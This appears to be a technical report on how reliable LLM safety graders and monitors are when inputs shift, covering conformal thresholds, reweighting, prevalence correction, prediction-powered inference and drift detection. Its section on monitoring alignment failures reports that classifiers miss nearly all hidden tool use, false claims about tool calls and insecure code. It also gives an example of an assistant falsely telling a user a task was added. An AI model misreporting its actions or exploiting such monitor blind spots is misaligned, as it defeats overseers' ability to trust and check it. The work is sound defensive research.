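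The test used two sets of replies to harmful requests: 7,040 from SORRY-Bench, of which human labelers had judged 30% unsafe, and 1,361 from StrongREJECT, of which they had judged 21% unsafe. GPT-5.4 voted eight times on whether each reply was a refusal, and the safety score was the share of votes for refusal. The share of unsafe replies that escaped review stayed close to the chosen limit on SORRY-Bench. On StrongREJECT, it slightly exceeded the limit for two of the three versions of the method. All three versions needed less human review than random selection, which would require reviewing 90% of replies to keep escapes at 10%.

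The guarantee for the basic version doesn't require exchangeability, but it becomes weak when harm is rare. The expected share that escapes can differ from the limit $\alpha$ by up to

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the threshold moves after each find, $\gamma$ is the spot-check rate and $n$ is the expected number of harmful replies. With $\eta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.05, this comes to about 2 percentage points for the roughly 2,100 unsafe replies in SORRY-Bench and 14 points for the 286 or so in StrongREJECT. For 1,000 replies of which 2% are harmful, it exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee is empty. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the human reviewer is always right, which is a strong assumption for topics such as self-harm, where even psychiatrists disagree.

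## Do the guarantees and corrections survive when the inputs change?

Grader H's developer set its abstention threshold using 200 labelled replies, following a method from Jung and colleagues. They prove the method's guarantee only for new items from the same population as the labelled ones. If the grader judges replies from a new model or to a new kind of request, that population changes, and the grader may make far more errors than the guarantee allows.

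### How a sound threshold stops working

At the 0.80 threshold, Grader H gave verdicts on 120 of the calibration replies and disagreed with people on seven. Suppose six of the 120 were news reports, a format the grader's declaration doesn't mention.

| Format | Verdicts | Disagreements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| News reports | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| All | 120 | 7 | 5.8% |

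Suppose also that these are the grader's true error rates, and that half of next month's verdicts concern news reports. The overall error rate will be about 19%, nearly twice the 10% limit. The error rate exceeds the limit once news reports make up a fifth of the verdicts. The grader may still report the same confidence and abstain as often, because it already gave wrong verdicts with high confidence on many news reports, and there are now more of them.

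### Reweighting the old labels

In this example, the error rate for each format has stayed the same and only the mix of formats has changed, so the developer can correct for the change by reweighting the old labels. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) does this for conformal prediction. It weights each calibration item by the density ratio $w(x)$, which is how common such an input is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. For news reports, the ratio is 50% over 5%, or 10. For ordinary answers, it is 50% over 95%, or about 0.53.

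Ordinary split conformal prediction counts every calibration item equally when it sets the width of an interval. The weighted version gives item $i$ the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

where $x$ is the new item. It sorts the calibration items by nonconformity score and adds up their shares until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The score at that point sets the width. The new item has a share too, but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite.

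Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on similar data, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of test conditions. Weighting by the density ratio raised the rate to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

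Weighting makes the old labels less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum w(x_i)^2}$$

which comes to about 23 for the 120 verdicts in the example, because half of the total weight rests on six news reports. The intervals can also become useless. Suppose the calibration set has 18 ordinary answers and one news report, and the new item is a news report. The new item's share is 34%, so the other shares can never add up to 90%, and the method has to report the whole severity scale. With this mix, it takes about 90 calibration items to get a narrower interval for a news report, compared with nine when there is no shift.

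The loss depends on how much of the population has a high ratio, so the largest ratio alone can be misleading. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for a small group of inputs and 0.99 for the rest. Bounds that use the maximum treat the calibration set as about 21 times smaller than it is, which is far too pessimistic.

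The developer also has to know the ratio, and can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability $\hat{p}$ of being new, the estimated ratio is $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$. This method requires new inputs but no new labels. It worked well for the wing data, which had five input variables. But text varies in far more ways, and Tibshirani and colleagues warn that these ratios are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

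Weighting can't correct for inputs that the old population lacked. If the calibration set has no replies in Korean, the ratio for Korean replies is infinite, and the English labels can't replace the missing Korean ones. The method also assumes that the same text would still get the same label, so it can't repair a threshold after the harm policy changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to adapt the method to a change in prevalence by weighting the calibration items by their labels instead of their inputs.

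Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certify or Refuse* that if a user knows only an upper limit on the ratio, no procedure can certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum acceptance rate for all such shifts, however much data it has. Their method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it had the true ratio, but only eight when it had to estimate it. None of these certificates was wrong. In a test on real data, where the questions shifted from Wikipedia articles to news stories, the method refused to certify anything.

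### Bounding the loss

A developer who can't estimate the ratio may still be able to limit how much of the guarantee is lost. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that coverage falls short of its target by at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}\left(R(Z), R(Z^i)\right)$$

Here $R(Z)$ is the list of nonconformity scores for the calibration items and the new one, and $R(Z^i)$ is the list after the new item has swapped places with calibration item $i$. The developer fixes the weights $\tilde{w}_i$ in advance, for instance to favour recent items. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If swapping the items does not change the distribution, the data are exchangeable and the guarantee is not weakened.

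The bound can be tighter because it compares scores rather than texts. In the news example, the share of news reports rose by 45 percentage points, so a bound based on the texts would allow the error rate to rise by at least that much, but the error rate rose by only 13 points. However, computing the scores of new items requires human labels, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the densities. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a tighter bound from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance. These bounds explain when a moderate shift is harmless, but a developer without new labels can rarely calculate them.

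### Tests of abstention under shift

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) was an early test of abstention in a language model, a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia passages. When the system's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on questions from its training source but only 45% of the time on questions from other sources. On an equal mixture of both kinds, it could answer 48.2% of questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

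Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, simpler model to predict the system's errors from its probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. This raised the share of questions answered to 56.1%. The error predictor's training data included one unfamiliar source, different from the one in the test, and the predictor helped most when the two sources were similar. A predictor trained only on familiar questions reached 53.7%. These figures use the best threshold for each test set. Finding that threshold requires the test answers, so the figures don't show whether a guarantee based on a threshold fixed earlier would have held.

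In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did fix the thresholds in advance, aiming for an error rate of at most 10%. They had small language models choose among listed options, as a grader does. They then tested three training runs of each model on nine test sets with changed subjects, class frequencies or options, which makes 27 tests per model. The table counts the tests in which the error rate exceeded 10%.

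| Rule for abstaining | Model with 0.6 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option, tested threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned error predictor, tested threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Conformal set, answer only if it has one option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |

The first two rules used the same kind of threshold test as Jung and colleagues, so the difference between them comes from the confidence score. The conformal sets did badly because they were never guaranteed to have a 10% error rate among the answers given. On two of the test sets, banking queries and financial tweets, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no threshold could have made that model useful there.

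The closest test to safety grading comes from *Conf-Guard* (2026), which calibrated a detector for multi-turn jailbreaks on 10 attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee occasionally failed, depending on the underlying classifier, but the detector was otherwise fairly robust. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which examines errors in AI agents' tool calls, found that violations under fixed thresholds increased with the size of the shift. It calibrated on three groups of tasks, tested on a fourth, and reported the results as observed compliance rather than a guarantee. That is a sensible way to report any threshold used outside the population it was calibrated on.

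### Correcting the flagged rate

Many users want to know what share of a model's outputs is harmful, and don't need every verdict to be right. If they know the grader's error rates, they can correct the share it flags. With $p$ for the flagged rate and $\pi$ for the true rate, the earlier formula for the share a grader flags becomes

$$p = (\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)\,\pi + (1 - \text{spec})$$

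Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Several recent papers apply it to language-model graders, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

Suppose a grader flags 18% of outputs, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The estimated true rate is then (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. If specificity has fallen to 0.82 on the new outputs, false alarms alone account for the 18%, and the true rate is zero. The same fall in sensitivity would only raise the estimate from 10% to 11%. When most outputs are harmless, the correction depends mainly on specificity.

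The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from the number of graded outputs. Suppose the grader has judged 2,000 outputs, and the developer measured its error rates on 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 10% ± 5.2 percentage points. Grading a million outputs would narrow the interval only to ± 4.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 old labels.

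Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive such intervals and a rule for dividing the labels between the two classes. In this example, applying the rule would mean labelling roughly 330 harmless and 70 harmful examples, which narrows the interval to ± 4.3 points. But having people directly label 400 randomly chosen new outputs would give an interval of ± 2.9 points and require no assumptions about the grader. By their formula, a grader with both error measures at 0.9 beats direct labelling only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven language models they tested was accurate enough to beat direct labelling on comparisons of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, though one did on an easier benchmark.

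The correction therefore saves labels mainly when someone reuses old ones, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction in a study of scientific peer review. The researchers checked a grader on 164 pairs of review comments and applied the resulting error rates to 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that this assumes the rates are constant across all those pairs.

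The correction can't make up for a grader that misses most of what it should find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, a result that gives very little information about how many defects there were. If such a grader flagged 10% of items, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the grader's specificity. The paper presents this range as an illustration because it measured sensitivity by kind of defect, not by individual item.

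### Sharing error rates between judged models

Developers comparing two models might measure the grader's error rates on one model and use them for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

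| Estimate | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, with a 95% interval entirely below −19 points. The grader was far better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information. The correction divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the strong bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

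The maths result is more worrying for routine use. The grader's $J$ was moderate for both models, at 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, so a developer might have considered shared error rates safe. The shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, but says a small difference is necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. The study doesn't concern harm, but a safety grader that reacts to one model's writing style would cause the same problem.

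### Combining many verdicts with a few fresh labels

Prediction-powered inference, which did best in Fiedler's comparison, doesn't require the grader's error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a small labelled sample with many machine predictions, and it makes no assumptions about the system that supplies them. For a rate of harm, a later version of the estimate is

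$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y}_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{lab}})$$

where $\bar{y}_{\text{lab}}$ is the share that people call harmful in the labelled sample, $\hat{p}_{\text{lab}}$ is the share the grader flags in that sample, and $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flags in the large unlabelled one. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1. The later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

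Suppose a grader flags 18% of 2,000 new outputs. People label another 200 outputs from the same traffic and call 11.5% of them harmful, while the grader flags 20% of those 200. The labelled sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of suspicious outputs than usual, so the method lowers the human estimate of 11.5%. With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate becomes 9.5%, and with $\lambda$ at 0.5 it becomes 10.5%.

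The choice of $\lambda$ affects whether the grader narrows the confidence interval. If 10% of outputs are harmful and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the 200 human labels alone give an interval of ± 4.2 points. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 widens it to ± 4.6, because the grader's false alarms add noise. The best value, a little under 0.5, narrows it to ± 3.3, as about 110 extra human labels would. With a worse grader, the best $\lambda$ is closer to zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels.

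### Which estimates stay unbiased under which shift

Prediction-powered inference is safe to use when the grader is poor, but not when the labels come from an older population that differs from the new one. Lee and colleagues compare five ways to estimate a rate and state what must stay the same between the labelled population and the new one for each to work. The table adds an example in which half of the old validation set was harmful, as in Grader H's, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity on that set were both 0.9. The true rate in the new population is 10%.

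| Estimate | What has to stay the same | Result if only prevalence changed | Result if specificity also fell to 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flagged rate | Uses no labels, so misses and false alarms must cancel | 18% | 25% |
| Old human labels alone | Prevalence | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference with old labels ($\lambda$ = 1) | Average gap between human and grader verdicts | 18% | 25% |
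| Old shares of harm among flagged and passed outputs, applied to new verdicts | Those two shares | 24% | 30% |
| Rogan-Gladen with old error rates | Sensitivity and specificity | 10% | 19% |

The fourth method, Rogan-Gladen, is a fuller version of the correction in the "Coin Flip" audit, which multiplied success rates by precision and ignored missed harm. Lee and colleagues found that it was the only method that remained unbiased in simulations where only prevalence differed. They conclude that it is robust to distribution shift under an assumption they consider mild, because developers usually run the same grader with the same prompt on old and new outputs.

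The assumption is a strong one for safety graders, because rewriting harmful replies as stories tripled the HarmBench classifier's misses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or prompt type could break it, and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. Their result supports using the Rogan-Gladen correction when harmful replies become rarer or more common but otherwise look the same. It doesn't support applying old error rates to a new model, attack or language.

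### What an old validation study can still supply

The old human labels remain useful as long as the harm policy stays the same. If the developer changes the grader or its prompt, they can rerun it on the labelled outputs to measure its new error rates without more human labelling, though those rates apply only to the old population.

Sensitivity and specificity can be reused when the new outputs come from the same cells as the old ones and only the prevalence of harm or the mix of cells has changed. Grader H's declaration lists error rates by topic, so a user whose traffic has shifted from fraud to weapons can correct each topic separately and combine the results. The user has to recalculate precision, accuracy and kappa for the new prevalence. The user also has to recalibrate any abstention threshold, using fresh labels or, if only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighted old ones.

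Fresh labels are needed when the judged model, elicitation method, language or format changes, but a first check can be small. If 10% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about 180 harmless ones, enough to detect a fall in specificity from 0.9 to 0.82 about nine times in ten. The same 200 labels can also be used in prediction-powered inference, which estimates the rate of harm without the old error rates.

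Sensitivity is harder to check this way, because the 200 outputs would include only about 20 harmful ones, or two if the true rate were 1%. A developer who needs to measure sensitivity has to look for harmful examples deliberately, as Afrasyab did with the medical answers.

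## How can out-of-range inputs be detected without new labels?

Users who know that the traffic has changed can have people label a fresh sample, but often nobody announces the change, such as when a customer starts pasting in Korean text or a supplier updates the judged model. Developers can look for such changes without labels by checking whether each input differs from those used to validate the grader, or whether a batch or stream has shifted overall. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software library for both tasks and treats them as different questions. The share of news reports in a stream can rise from 5% to 50% without any single reply looking odd, and one bizarre reply can turn up in a stream that hasn't changed.

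### Checks on a single input

The simplest checks compare metadata, such as reply length or the version of the policy document, with the precise limits in the declaration. They cover only the properties the developer thought to list.

More general methods score how unfamiliar each input is, using a reference set of familiar inputs but no labels. For a grader, the reference set should consist of the inputs on which people checked it, or unlabelled inputs produced in the same way. The training data of its underlying model would be a poor substitute, because the model may have been trained on millions of words of Swahili although nobody has tested it as a grader in Swahili. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is blurry for models trained on so much of the web.

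One such score is a distance. A language model converts a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers taken from its internal activations, and texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding $z$ from the reference set is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reference embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the reference embeddings vary. A difference counts for more if it lies in a direction in which familiar texts hardly vary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a simpler measure based on the angle between embeddings also worked very well with Llama models.

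Chemists use nearly the same measure to define the domain of models that predict a substance's effects from its structure. If $X$ is a table with one row of measured properties for each of the $n$ substances used to build the model, the leverage of a new substance with properties $x$ is

$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x, \qquad h^* = \frac{3(k+1)}{n}$$

where $k$ is the number of properties and $h^*$ is the warning level. The average leverage of the original substances is $(k+1)/n$, so the rule flags anything above three times the average. *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* explains the link to the Mahalanobis distance. In *QSAR study and rustic ligand-based virtual screening*, the warning level was 0.44, and a prediction for a substance above it counted as an extrapolation that might be unreliable.

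This rule suits models with few inputs. If Grader H's developer summarised each of the 1,200 validation replies with 20 numbers, the warning level would be about 0.05. But an embedding often contains several thousand numbers. When there are more numbers than replies, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, so the leverage can't be calculated. The developer would have to shorten the embeddings or collect many more reference replies.

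Text likelihood is another possible score. The developer trains a language model on familiar texts and calculates how surprising it finds a new one. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones. The garbled text that some jailbreaks produce should have a very high perplexity. A short odd passage in a normal reply is harder to detect because perplexity is an average. If 290 tokens have an average surprise ($-\ln p$) of 2 and ten have a surprise of 8, perplexity rises only from 7.4 to 9.0. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also describes a method that compares the likelihoods under a fine-tuned model and the original one, which should help to separate unfamiliar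 text from text that merely contains rare words.

### From a score to a p-value

A distance of 31 means little by itself. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to turn any such score into a p-value with a known false alarm rate. The developer holds back $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in building the score, and calculates

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-back inputs that score at least as high as } x}{n+1}$$

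Suppose Grader H's developer has held back 199 replies, and a new reply is at a distance of 31 from the average. If three of the 199 are at least that far away, the new reply's p-value is (1 + 3) / (199 + 1), or 0.02. A reply from the same population would get a p-value this low at most 2% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the new reply is out of range, and it doesn't show whether the grader's verdict is right.

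If the developer refers every reply with a p-value of 0.05 or less to a person, about 5% of familiar replies will be referred, on average over possible sets of held-back replies. With 199 held-back replies, about one developer in ten would get a set that gives an actual false alarm rate above 7%. Bates and colleagues also provide adjusted p-values that protect against such sets, although using these p-values sometimes detects fewer outliers.

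A 5% limit on the false-alarm rate would still flag about 100 of 2,000 familiar replies. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged replies to a chosen level $\alpha$, and Bates and colleagues prove that it works with conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values and flags the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$.

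A small reference set makes this procedure insensitive. With 199 held-back replies, no p-value can be below 0.005. With 2,000 new replies and $\alpha$ at 10%, the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 replies reach that minimum. To flag a single strange reply, the developer would need about 20,000 held-back replies. Collecting that many may be practical, since nobody has to label them.

### A trial on safety classifiers

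In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity scores help a safety classifier catch kinds of misconduct that were missing from its training. Existing classifiers have trained on such large safety datasets that failures new to them are hard to find, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They added a weighted unfamiliarity score to the classifier's harm score and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged with a 9-billion-parameter model.

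| Conversations | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| False claims about software tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
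| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both scores raised the average over the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure from 31.3% to 39.2%. (The paper's headline figures, 38.8% and 45.7%, also include the familiar kinds.) In another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger used alone. But the gains came on failures the classifier already caught fairly often, and the combinations still missed nearly everything on the three kinds it almost always missed. Taking the highest score from five separately trained classifiers didn't help because their outputs were so similar, like the overlapping mistakes in the "Coin Flip" audit.

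The distance score flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. Feng and colleagues reduced this false alarm rate to 7.6% by adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the reference set, and they present this as an easy way for developers to remove false alarms.

However, the original alarms were correct for enforcing a grader's range, because nobody had shown that the classifier could recognise harm in Swahili. Twenty harmless samples were enough to stop the alarms, but testing sensitivity at the 5% standard requires at least 59 harmful ones. Inputs should therefore be added to the reference set only after the grader has passed a test on them.

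### Comparing whole batches

A developer can check whether a new batch of inputs has shifted from the old data with a two-sample test, which estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same population. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions on image classifiers. Raw images have too many dimensions for most tests, so they first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best method overall used the classifier's output probabilities. For each class, it measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities, then corrected for testing several classes at once.

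| Size of the simulated shift | Detected with 100 new images | Detected with 1,000 | Detected with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. Only 25% of these shifts were detected from 100 images, and 54% from 1,000. A weekly test on a few hundred replies could therefore miss a new attack that a small share of users has adopted.

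A grader's harm scores are easy to test in the same way, but the result can be ambiguous. Higher scores may mean that the judged model is producing more harm or that the grader is making more false alarms. Half of Grader H's validation replies were harmful by design, so almost any real traffic would differ from them. A better comparison sample is ordinary traffic from a period when people checked the grader's verdicts.

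Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test detects differences that don't matter. With 200 scores in each sample, a gap between the two distributions is significant at the 5% level only if it reaches about 14 percentage points. With 2,000 in each, about 4 points is enough. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, apparently because of how people had drawn the sixes, but the shift did no noticeable harm to the classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then labelling the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. But it measures accuracy on the most unusual inputs, which may be worse than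 accuracy on the rest.

Bates and colleagues prove that a simpler batch test, which combines the conformal p-values of all the new replies with a standard formula such as Fisher's, can raise too many false alarms. All the p-values depend on the same held-back inputs, so an unlucky set makes many of them too low together. If the batch is three times as large as the held-back set, Fisher's test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of about 20.5%.

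### Watching a stream

Repeating a batch test every day also produces false alarms. If each daily test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal test martingales, which keep a running total of the evidence and limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

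The method works like a series of bets. Each new item gets a p-value from a comparison with all the items so far. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to make money by betting on them. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, after each p-value, multiplies it by

$$1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $\epsilon$ is $-1$ for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With $\epsilon$ at $-1$, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would take the capital past 100. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the capital ever reaches a level $c$ in an unchanged stream with a probability of at most $1/c$. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the stream runs.

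In one experiment, Vovk and colleagues switched a stream from white wines to red ones. A martingale that needed no labels, only each wine's distance from the nearest training example, raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Martingales that used the true quality ratings took between 55 and 720, depending on the prediction model and the score. However, the distance-based martingale would also have raised an alarm if the change had not made the predictions worse.

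The gambler's capital shrinks while nothing changes, so a late change takes longer to detect. Vovk and colleagues therefore compare the current capital with its lowest earlier value. This rule no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees that the expected wait for one is at least $c$ items. If an alarm doesn't come soon after a change, it may not come at all, because the new kind of input gradually becomes part of the history and stops looking unusual.

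*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the old data to avoid alarms about mild shifts, as in conformal prediction under an input shift. The main martingale raises an alarm only if the reweighted data no longer fit, while a second martingale monitors the inputs alone. If only the main one raises an alarm, the correct labels for familiar inputs have probably changed. In the paper's hospital example, a new microbe makes children much sicker than a model would predict from their age. The inputs alone can't reveal such a change, so the main martingale requires the true outcomes, and a grader's developer would have to keep collecting human labels.

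### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Even reliable detection of a shift doesn't show whether the grader has become less accurate. Several methods try to estimate its accuracy from its confidence. The best known is probably Average Thresholded Confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old items below it equals the grader's error rate on those items. The share of new items below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the new batch.

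Grader H disagreed with people on 30 of 200 calibration replies, or 15%. The developer would set the confidence threshold so that the grader's confidence falls below it on 30 of those replies. If its confidence falls below the threshold on 22% of next month's replies, the estimated error rate is 22%. Garg and colleagues found that this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on a range of image and text datasets. The method fails if the grader is confidently wrong, as Grader H was on about a third of the news reports it judged. As such reports became more common, the estimate could have stayed the same while the true error rate more than tripled.

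*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns such estimates into a decision about whether to use a classifier on a new dataset. It combines 12 signals, such as the top probability and its lead over the next one, to predict how likely each verdict is to be correct. A statistical test then checks whether the average predicted chance of being correct on the new data is at most a chosen margin below the average on the old test data. The filter returns "suitable" if the evidence for this is strong enough, and "inconclusive" otherwise. That default is sensible for a grader, because a lack of evidence of a problem doesn't show that an input is in range.

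The filter did well in tests. On satellite images from different years and regions, the classifier's accuracy had dropped by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter approved it in none of these. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, 93.3% of the filter's decisions were correct, and it wrongly approved the classifier in only 0.2% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. But the toxicity test used only data from the original distribution, so it provides little evidence about how well the filter works on new kinds of text.

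Pouget and colleagues also show that the filter's false approval rate is guaranteed only if the predicted probabilities are accurate on the new data, which can't be checked without labels. They suggest labelling a small sample from time to time and adjusting the margin. For example, if the filter predicts that the grader is 88% accurate on the new data, but it is 80% accurate on the labelled sample, the prediction is 8 points too high. If the margin allows a 5-point drop in accuracy and the predictions on the old data are accurate, the filter should then approve the grader only if its predicted accuracy is at least 3 points higher on the new data than on the old.

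The filter could also miss a serious failure when harm is rare. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a grader whose sensitivity falls from 90% to zero loses 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, less than the 3-point drop that the filter reliably detected. Pouget and colleagues say that the method doesn't address safety-critical uses in which individual errors matter, and that it assumes nobody is trying to fool it.

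### Why no detector is enough

An input's familiarity doesn't determine whether the grader judges it correctly. In one example from the trial by Feng and colleagues, an assistant tells the user that it has added a task to a to-do list, although the software returned an error. The classifier passed this response, which differs by only a few words from the successful calls in the training data. A grader may also judge some unfamiliar inputs well. For example, the training and test sets of MNIST differ measurably, yet a classifier trained on one works on the other.

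Distance, likelihood and two-sample tests on the texts cannot detect a change in the harm policy, because such a change does not alter the inputs. The metadata check on the policy document is worth keeping alongside these more sophisticated methods because it can detect the change.

Detection also has formal limits. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn from familiar examples alone to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If news reports make up 5% of familiar texts and half of unfamiliar ones, the best way to treat a news report depends on how much of the traffic is unfamiliar, which can't be learned from familiar examples. Detection can be impossible even without overlap, roughly when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector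 has limited flexibility. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version by the same group, extends the results to the AUROC, so ranking inputs by unfamiliarity instead of setting a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that some cases without overlap remain impossible under a weaker standard of success.

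These theorems apply to detectors that must handle any kind of out-of-range input. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is possible under narrower conditions, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in subject and style. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations. Grader H's developer could start with the inputs that the declaration excludes, running stories, code and text in other languages through the detector and publishing the share of each that it flags.

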